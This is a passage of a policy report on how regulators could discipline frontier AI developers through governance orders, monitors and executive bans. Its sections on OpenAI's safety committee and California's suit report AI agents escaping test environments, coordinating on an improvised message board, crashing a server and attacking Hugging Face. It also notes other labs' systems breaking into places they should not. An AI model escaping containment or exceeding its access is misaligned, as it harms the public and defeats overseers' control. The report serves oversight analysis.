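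An outside monitor is a person or firm that works inside the company, reads its documents, interviews its staff and reports to the supervisor. The company normally pays, so the supervisor should choose the monitor and have the sole power to dismiss it.

Finally, an order can protect staff who raise concerns. SB 53 already requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and forbids retaliation. An order could also let staff report directly to the monitor and cancel any contract that punishes people for speaking out. OpenAI, for example, had exit agreements under which departing staff could lose vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped them in 2024 after press reports.

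### The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

The nearest thing to a governance order for a frontier developer came from two state attorneys general. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. The two could have complicated or perhaps halted the restructuring, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

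OpenAI changed its plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept control of it. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, on terms that they had negotiated. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the following:

- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
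- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It has an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
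- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the for-profit company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives what its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Independent directors must form a majority of the for-profit board.
- OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

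The committee has nearly all the formal powers a supervisor would want it to have, but the means of enforcing them are weaker. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and does not provide for an outside monitor. The for-profit board decides which of its own directors count as independent. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the nonprofit received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, and OpenAI did not answer questions about protecting the nonprofit's independence. A stake of that size gives the nonprofit a financial interest in fast growth.

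The attorneys general could bargain only because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, so no state could have obtained the same terms from them in this way. An AI safety supervisor would need a statute that lets it issue such orders whenever it finds a weakness.

### What the safety committee did in 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain treats this as an encouraging sign but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is at least evidence that directors will use a power to delay a release.

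Much less is known about what the committee did before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. As early as May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

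The interventions Kolter described all concerned releases, but this failure happened during testing. The committee's formal remit also covers development, but its members are part-time directors, and the advocacy groups found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

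The table gives the position on some of the other terms in early September 2026, as the advocacy groups saw it.

| Term | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board | None yet, with the deadline in late October; two new directors joined both boards in July |
| A majority of independent directors | Sam Altman is the only manager on the board, but many others have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the industry |
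| The committee's contractual right of approval | OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as "safety and security" |
| A yearly public report | Not yet due |

Both directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A supervisor could prevent arguments about such ties by defining independence in the order. The order could also require staff to tell the committee within a day whenever an agent leaves its test environment, and give the committee the power to stop the evaluation.

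EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, had urged Bonta in May, before the attack, to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Musk's trial.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on similar subjects. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so nobody could take a company to court under it for dismissing its auditor or ignoring its board committee. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* also describes the accord as nonbinding.

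The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no one has said which agency judges whether AI companies keep the commitments in this year's agreements with the government, or what would count as a failure. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Companies may therefore treat a voluntary agreement as compulsory, but they would be trying to please officials without a published standard to meet or a clear way to appeal.

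### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the for-profit company. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and did not follow its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

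In its complaint, the state blames the attack on a company culture that puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports. APRA gave Commonwealth Bank a capital add-on for similar weaknesses, but APRA could act on its own judgement, while Bonta has to prove his case in court.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office says it does not know the full scale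 of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to develop and test its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants the defendants to return money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender profits, and each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

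If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. Even so, a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

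OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to "single out OpenAI" for a problem all the big AI companies have found in their own models, CBS News reports. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems broke into places they should not have. Those disclosures support his complaint, but they do not address the allegation that OpenAI monitored its tests badly. According to NPR, the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

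Bonta did not sue over a breach of the 2025 memorandum. One likely reason is that the memorandum mostly prescribes structures, and OpenAI can point to a committee, a chair and a right of approval. Quarterly meetings also do not seem to have given Bonta's office the information it wanted.

### Evidence from monitors and consent orders

The first of Facebook's two privacy orders, from 2012, required the company to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, PwC, concluded that the controls had worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data about Facebook users.

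The FTC's 2019 order, which came with the $5 billion fine, was much stricter. It required an independent privacy committee on the board and compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify each quarter that the company complied, and a false certification could bring civil and criminal penalties. The new assessor had to gather evidence independently rather than rely mainly on what managers said.

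In 2023 the FTC said this assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. Meta, as the company is now called, rejected the FTC's accusations and challenged the proceedings in court. If the assessor was right, the second order improved detection much more than conduct, at least in its first few years. Better detection is still valuable to a supervisor, which can act only on the weaknesses it knows about.

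Boeing's January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, made after two crashes of the 737 MAX, did not require an independent monitor. The company promised a better compliance programme and reported on its own progress. The agreement was due to expire two days after a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024. That May, the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce the programme properly. Boeing disputed this.

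Research on American police departments compares orders with and without monitors more directly. Li Sian Goh's *Going Local* (2020) found that federal intervention was associated with about 29% fewer killings by police where a court appointed a monitor, and had no clear effect where there was no monitor. This result fits the Boeing case, though police departments are very different from AI companies, and courts may have appointed monitors in places that were more ready to change.

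Better evidence about companies is hard to get because monitors' reports usually stay secret. Veronica Root Martinez argues in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) for publishing more about how monitorships turn out. An AI supervisor could publish a summary of each monitor's findings while withholding details that would help attackers.

### Compliance on paper

Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that many companies adopt compliance structures that look good to courts and regulators but do little to prevent misconduct. A developer could easily appoint a safety chief and give the committee a thick file before each meeting, yet go on ignoring the safety team. The structures might even protect the developer in court, where managers could cite them as proof that they took safety seriously.

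A supervisor could instead order a result and leave the method to the company. In 2025, Bonta demanded that OpenAI make ChatGPT safer for children, but told The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how."

If a developer oversees its agents badly, the order could require it to pass unannounced drills. Over six months, the monitor would have 20 harmless agents try to leave their test environments. Staff would have to stop each one within an hour and tell the safety committee within a day. By comparison, OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that caught only 80% of such escapes would have about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of passing every drill.

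Besides checking results, the supervisor would still want a safety chief and a committee to look for dangers that drills miss. Drills cover only the failures that the monitor has thought of, and the supervisor cannot wait for a catastrophe to reveal the rest. It could judge the chief and the committee by their decisions, checking how often the committee changed a plan and what happened to the people who raised the problem.

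A supervisor can also keep the order in force until someone independent has verified the repair. Facebook's orders each ran for 20 years and Boeing's agreement for three, so neither company could end its obligations early by finishing the work. A capital add-on rewards a company for finishing, and a governance order can do the same if it ends when the monitor confirms the results. The order should define those results at the start, or the supervisor and the company may spend months arguing about what they mean, as the Federal Reserve and Wells Fargo did.

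Verification puts more pressure on a company if something valuable depends on the result. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied. An AI supervisor could forbid a developer to release its next model until the developer passed the drills. At the earlier rate of $400 million a month, a developer that needed two extra months would lose $800 million, so its managers would have a strong reason to listen to the safety team.

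## Removing and barring executives

A governance order can require a developer to set up a new safety committee but leave the same people running the company. If those people are the problem, the supervisor needs powers over individuals. An approval power lets it vet people before the company appoints them. A personal fine leaves an executive in the job, while removal takes away their current post. Prohibition bars someone from similar posts at other companies, for a few years or for life, even if they have already left the developer.

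Approval is the easiest of these to use, because the applicant has to satisfy the supervisor and nobody depends on the applicant yet. If the supervisor has doubts, it can tell the company privately, and the company will often withdraw the name. But approval doesn't cover people already in office unless the law makes them apply too. When Britain introduced its regime for senior bankers in 2016, most people who already held equivalent posts kept them without a full application. A law for frontier AI would have to decide whether founders already in office must apply, and a new supervisor would probably be afraid to reject one in its first month.

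### The American test for removing a banker

American bank supervisors can remove and bar directors, officers, employees and controlling shareholders under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e). According to *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's enforcement manual, the supervisor has to prove three things.

1. Misconduct: the person broke a law, a final order, a written agreement or a written condition, took part in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, or breached their duty of loyalty and care to the bank.
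2. Effect: the bank lost money or suffered other damage, or probably will; or the misconduct harmed or could have harmed depositors; or the person gained from it.
3. Culpability: the person was dishonest, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

Willful disregard means knowingly taking an abnormal risk. Continuing disregard means persisting in the misconduct despite an obvious risk, which is close to recklessness. A job title is not enough to prove either. Supervisors look at what the person knew, what they did, and whether they ignored warnings from auditors or regulators.

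At a hearing inside the agency, the supervisor has to show that its charges are more likely true than not. An order issued after a contested hearing generally takes effect 30 days later, so that the person can go to court first. In an extreme case, such as an immediate threat to the bank, the supervisor can suspend someone before the hearing.

Suppose the head of product at an AI developer released a model after the safety team had warned three times in writing that its tests were unfinished. If the licence required the tests, the release would be misconduct, and the warnings would be good evidence of willful disregard. The effect would be harder to prove, because the release brought in $400 million and hurt no one. The supervisor would have to show that the head of product earned a bonus from the release or that it would probably damage the company. An AI law should therefore count danger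 to the public as an effect.

Congress has already adapted the test for government-sponsored mortgage companies such as Fannie Mae. That version, published on GovInfo, is almost the same but leaves out depositors, since these companies have none.

In 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, redefined "unsafe or unsound" practices in a rule that gives material financial risks priority over weak policies and processes. The rule applies only to institutions, not to individual bankers (Cooley, *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs*; OCC, 2026). An AI law that copied the new definition would miss most of what a safety supervisor cares about.

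An AI supervisor might also have to go to court instead of holding its own hearings. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the stock-market regulator could not impose penalties for securities fraud without offering a jury trial. So far, this rule has not extended to bank supervisors. Orrick's *Fifth Circuit upholds OCC enforcement action* (2025) reports that one appeals court upheld industry bans and $250,000 in penalties against two former executives of a failed Texas bank. In August 2026 another court upheld the FDIC's procedure, but called the question a "close and challenging call", according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Bank supervisors can point to a long history of federal control of banking, which a new AI agency would lack.

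### How often American supervisors use the power

Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to remove bankers in 1933, hoping bankers would then listen to their supervisors' informal advice. The Fed seldom uses this power. *The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand 2022) counts 289 removal orders from 1980 to 2019, or about seven a year, at institutions that recently employed about 2.77 million people.

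Lin and Menand examined 187 orders against people at American institutions between 1989 and 2019. Of these, 173 barred people who no longer worked in banking. Only seven permanently removed someone still in their job, most recently in 2001. In the early 1990s, more than three-quarters of the orders concerned presidents, chief executives, chairs and other directors. In the last five years of the period, 72% barred low- and mid-level staff whose banks had already dismissed them. One order barred a former teller who had stolen $21,200. They found only three orders for poor oversight or reckless management, and none against a senior executive of a major American bank.

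Other agencies have been more active. From 2008 to September 2013, the FDIC barred or removed 86 people connected with failed banks, while the Fed acted against four. The counts also leave out people whose boards dismissed them after a supervisor spoke to the board privately, and much of the power's effect may come from such dismissals.

Senior executives are hard to remove or bar partly because the supervisor has to prove what they knew, and in a large bank the evidence usually implicates someone several levels down. Supervisors also consider a lifetime ban, the usual order, too harsh for anything short of bad faith. And a case against a chief executive leads people to ask why the supervisor noticed nothing. This problem would be worse for an AI supervisor whose staff had been reading the company's documents all along.

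Lin and Menand propose shorter and narrower bans. In the early 1980s the Fed barred some people for only two or three years, or from only one institution. They would also make failure to supervise a separate ground for removal, so that a chief executive could lose the job for having no system for reporting problems to senior management. Company lawyers object that officials would second-guess business decisions about how to organise a firm. Lin and Menand answer that bank executives serve the public as well as shareholders. That argument applies at least as strongly to a company whose mistakes could kill people who never bought its products.

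### Stumpf, Tolstedt and the executives who fought

Wells Fargo, whose growth the Fed capped in 2018, is the main case in which supervisors sanctioned the top leadership of a large bank. The OCC alleged that misconduct in selling accounts lasted from 2002 to October 2016. John Stumpf, the chief executive, retired that month (RegReport, *Wells Fargo former CEO fined $17.5 million, barred from bank, action shows*, 2020). In January 2020, more than three years after he left, the OCC (2020) announced that he had agreed to a ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. By then he had forfeited shares worth about $41 million and the bank had taken back about $28 million in pay, according to BankersOnline's *Former Wells Fargo CEO banned and fined $17.5M* (2020). The supervisor's penalty was about a fifth of the $86.5 million he lost in total.

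The case against Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, took longer. The OCC charged her in January 2020, seeking a ban and $25 million. She settled in March 2023, more than six years after leaving the bank, for a ban and $17 million (OCC, 2023).

Three other executives refused to settle. Five years after the charges, and after a 38-day hearing, the OCC (2025) ordered them to pay a total of $18.5 million and barred one of them, the former risk officer Claudia Russ Anderson. They appealed. The OCC then settled with two of them for a total of $150,000 and with Russ Anderson without any payment, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* (2025) reports that the OCC also dropped the ban on her. The three settlements came to less than 1% of the $18.5 million, while the eight people who settled earlier had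 paid about $43 million.

The settlements may reflect weaknesses in these cases more than any general problem with removal, because the judge's rulings at the hearing had drawn harsh criticism and the OCC had issued its orders six days before a change of government. But a rich executive with good lawyers could reasonably conclude that holding out is worthwhile.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

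After the 2008 crisis, senior British bankers could often say that a failure had been someone else's responsibility. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, is meant to prevent this. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for, and regulators approve the person before they start. If something goes wrong, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it has to prove its case.

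1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which it happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach or stop it.

The government originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea. Even so, the test is much easier for a regulator to meet than the American one, because the regulator does not have to prove dishonesty or knowledge. A manager who knew nothing may be liable for failing to find out. To bar someone, the regulator must also show that they are not a "fit and proper" person for the work.

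In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on the supplier's assurances that the system was ready without checking them well enough. The fine was small and came five years after the failure, but regulators did not have to show that he had been dishonest.

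British regulators have completed only a handful of cases against senior managers. Jes Staley of Barclays kept his job when they fined him in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They later sought to bar him for approving a misleading letter to them about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, more than three years after he left the bank. Critics can fairly say that Britain, like the United States, rarely bars top executives while they still hold their jobs.

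Supporters reply that naming a responsible person changes how that person behaves long before any enforcement case. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms are unlikely to tell their own regulator otherwise. Still, the mechanism is believable, because a manager who will have to answer for an area has a good reason to ask awkward questions about it and to refuse the job if there aren't enough staff to do it.

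### Naming people at an AI developer

Aviation offers a precedent for choosing the posts. American airlines must name a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector. A frontier developer's list might look like this.

| Post | What the person answers for | A reasonable step |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The safety team's staff and authority, and any area without another named person | Reads a monthly list of unanswered safety warnings |
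| Head of research | Training runs and automated research | Decides before a run starts which test results would stop it |
| Head of product | Public releases | Reads the complete test results and records why any gap is acceptable |
| Head of internal systems | Models used inside the company, and test environments | Has someone outside the testing team try to break out of each environment |
| Head of security | Protection of the model's weights | Hires outsiders to attempt a theft |
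| Head of safety | The quality of the tests, and passing on warnings | Tells the board when managers overrule a warning |

The head of safety should not be held responsible for a release they opposed. Otherwise managers would have a convenient person to blame, and sensible people would not take the post.

Whether a person acted reasonably depends on what they knew, or should have arranged to know, when they made the decision. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's staff advised that a suspicious evaluation could continue. Under British-style rules, OpenAI would already have named one person responsible for its test environments. The supervisor would find out whether reports like this reached that person, whether they asked what the agents were doing, and why they let the evaluation continue.

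A wrong decision alone would not justify a penalty. An executive who had consulted an independent engineer, cut the agents' internet access and recorded the reasons for continuing would have a good defence, even if the agents had found a way out. An executive who had never arranged to receive such reports would have little defence. The supervisor should publish examples like these, because AI safety has few settled standards and it would otherwise be easy to judge executives by the outcome.

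No frontier AI law in force in the EU or the American states lets a regulator remove or bar an executive, and none of the proposals described earlier appears to include such a power. The criminal penalties in the FRONTIER Act and Jayapal's charter would both need a trial. The nearest existing power is that of federal courts to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from running a public company. It would cover a developer that had sold shares to the public and misled investors about safety, but not one that had told investors the truth about its poor safety practices.

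### Founders with voting control

Even a small chance of a ban can deter a hired manager. Suppose the head of product earns $10 million a year and expects to work for another ten years. A lifetime ban would cost them $100 million, less whatever they could earn in another industry. Releasing a model early would gain the company $400 million, but the manager's own reward might be a $2 million bonus. If they could earn nothing elsewhere, their expected loss would exceed that bonus once the chance of a ban rose above 2%.

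A founder who owns 15% of the company gets $60 million of that gain and keeps the shares after a ban. The founder may also still choose who runs the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls around 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. If a supervisor removed him as chief executive, he could appoint a loyal successor and replace any director who objected.

In American banking law, a ban also covers voting. According to the FDIC manual, a barred person may not vote for a bank's directors, and even a major shareholder needs permission to vote on a single transaction. An AI law could do the same, or give a barred founder's votes to an independent trustee until the ban ends. Founders would fight this much harder than a fine. They could also telephone their former colleagues, so the supervisor would need company staff willing to report the calls.

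### The reversals at OpenAI and Nvidia

Two well-known executives without voting control lost their posts and returned within two weeks. No regulator had ordered their removal, but both cases show the pressure such an order would face.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him, and Altman had no shares with which to outvote them. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to him and anyone who followed. The dismissal had also put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

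Unlike the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, a regulator's ban could have stopped Microsoft from giving him a similar post. Staff could still have resigned, but they would have had no obvious place to go together. A regulator could also have published its evidence, whereas the board gave employees almost none.

Jensen Huang left Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. His departure followed reports of affairs, one of them with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying. China denies that she was a spy. Huang told members of Congress on 1 December that he did not believe she was one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). At the time of his departure, Congress was also investigating whether Nvidia's chips had illegally reached China.

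Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. Five days later its chairman said the directors had accepted it unanimously and did not intend to bring him back, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*, an Associated Press timeline. President Trump then lobbied for Huang publicly and privately, and Vice President JD Vance also urged the board to bring him back. The directors voted to reinstate him on 22 November, according to a company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Nvidia announced the reinstatement the next day, 11 days after announcing his resignation.

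Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump had dialled into the board meeting, which he has not confirmed. Nvidia said its directors had relied on government assurances that Huang's return posed no national security risk, although the federal investigation was still open.

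Nvidia's shares rose by 31% that day. The company has roughly 24 billion shares, so its value rose by more than $900 billion, far more than any fine could take away. A supervisor that removed such an executive would immediately face opposition from shareholders, staff and possibly the president. If the president could dismiss the supervisor's head, the supervisor would be in an even weaker position than Nvidia's board.

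A partial removal is easier to defend than a full one. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk over his claim that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, and asked a court to bar him from running any public company. Tesla's shares fell about 14% the next day. Musk settled within two days, giving up the chairmanship for three years and paying $20 million, but he remained chief executive. The settlement did not make him careful, and five months later the SEC went back to court, accusing him of breaking it with another tweet.

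An AI supervisor could leave a founder in office but suspend their authority over releases and training runs for a year. A named deputy would make those decisions, and the founder could not dismiss the deputy or set their pay. Staff and customers would have little reason to revolt, since the founder would still be there. The supervisor could extend the order if its people inside the company found that the deputy was only approving the founder's decisions.

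## Sanctioning companies the government depends on

President Trump's lobbying for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shows how far a government may go for a national champion, a company whose success it treats as a national interest. If frontier developers are also national champions, a supervisor's harsher sanctions may be useless against them.

1. The state needs the developer's models, the growth it brings, and its help in staying ahead of China.
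2. A severe sanction would damage all of these.
3. Officials know this, so they will not impose one.
4. The developer knows that officials will hold back, so it ignores their threats.

All four premises contain some truth, but the third is weaker than it sounds.

### Whether the state needs one developer or several

American officials want a strong AI industry. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) quotes Trump telling technology executives in September that the country leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way. Trump also sees AI as a driver of the stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value in the days after Huang resigned, so a president who worries about share prices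 has reason to protect even one company.

But a government that needs the industry can often manage without one developer for a while. In February 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its Claude models had "exquisite capabilities", but that his department had many other suppliers. The first premise would be much stronger if one developer were far ahead of the rest, or if government systems could run on only one company's models. A government can stay free to impose sanctions by buying from at least two developers and practising the switch between them.

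### How much damage a sanction would do

A sanction on one developer may not reduce the country's lead by much. Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and a supervisor holds back the leading American developer for two months. If no other American company is close, the lead shrinks to four months. If a second American developer is only two weeks behind the first, the lead shrinks to five and a half months. An order to give the safety team more authority might not reduce the lead at all. Sanctions that make a developer guard its model weights better would protect the lead, because a Chinese thief could steal poorly guarded weights overnight.

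American prosecutors have long worried about destroying a company by accident. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, the firm collapsed and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. But Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. His result suggests that officials can overestimate the danger, although prosecutors may have avoided charging the most fragile companies.

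### Too big to jail

The best evidence for the third premise comes from banking. In December 2012 HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted an outside monitor for five years. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges if the bank kept to the terms (a deferred prosecution agreement).

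A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that Justice Department leaders had overruled the department's money-laundering specialists, who had recommended prosecution. Britain's finance minister had warned American officials that charges could threaten financial stability. In March 2013 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them, though he later denied that any bank was too big to jail.

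Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied 255 deferred prosecution agreements and similar deals from 2001 to 2012 in *Too Big to Jail* (2014). Large companies were prominent among those that got such deals, while most companies convicted in court were small. In about two-thirds of the deals, prosecutors charged no individual employees.

Prosecutors became bolder after public criticism. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and JPMorgan and Citicorp, a Citigroup subsidiary, did so in 2015. All four stayed in business because regulators chose not to take away their licences. A New York regulator instead barred BNP Paribas from some of its dollar payment business for a year. Officials seem to have been less afraid to punish a large bank once they had a sanction it could survive.

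### American pressure on European regulators

The American government protects its technology companies abroad as well as at home. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs on countries that taxed or fined these companies unfairly. That September, the European Commission postponed a fine on Google's advertising business after the EU's trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation.

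After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the EU's law on online platforms. The American trade office also named European companies that might face restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral.

In the Google case, the pressure delayed a fine by days but did not prevent it. It may have had more effect on cases that never became public, or on the size of fines, but outsiders cannot easily measure this. Canada, a smaller country, gave way completely. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

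### What the companies seem to believe

Developers take government orders seriously, so they probably don't think they are untouchable. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the evening it received the government's order. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers, presumably because it fears what Congress might do.

Some developers have also asked for binding rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Amodei wants regulation to cover every American frontier developer, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. These requests are only weak evidence against the fourth premise, because a company may want rules that would also restrain its rivals, and it may hope to help write them.

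### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The American government has already punished one of its leading AI developers severely, which is strong evidence against the third premise. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute with Anthropic began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the defence department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to let its models be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

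On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, because they treat Anthropic as both dangerous and essential.

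After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, giving some agencies up to six months to replace it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Its lawyers later described much narrower restrictions in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary.

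Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its revenue run rate still reached more than $65 billion by the end of July. The company could afford to lose the government as a customer, since even the full two-year, $200 million defence agreement was worth only $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of that run rate. The government seems to have found it harder to do without the company. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

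These events suggest revising the third premise. Officials may punish a national champion when it defies them, but hold back when its conduct mainly endangers the public. An AI safety supervisor would have to act when the danger is to the public, and the Anthropic dispute gives little reason to expect that it would.

### Opposite rulings in two courts

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a law on defence purchasing, along with most of the wider ban. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

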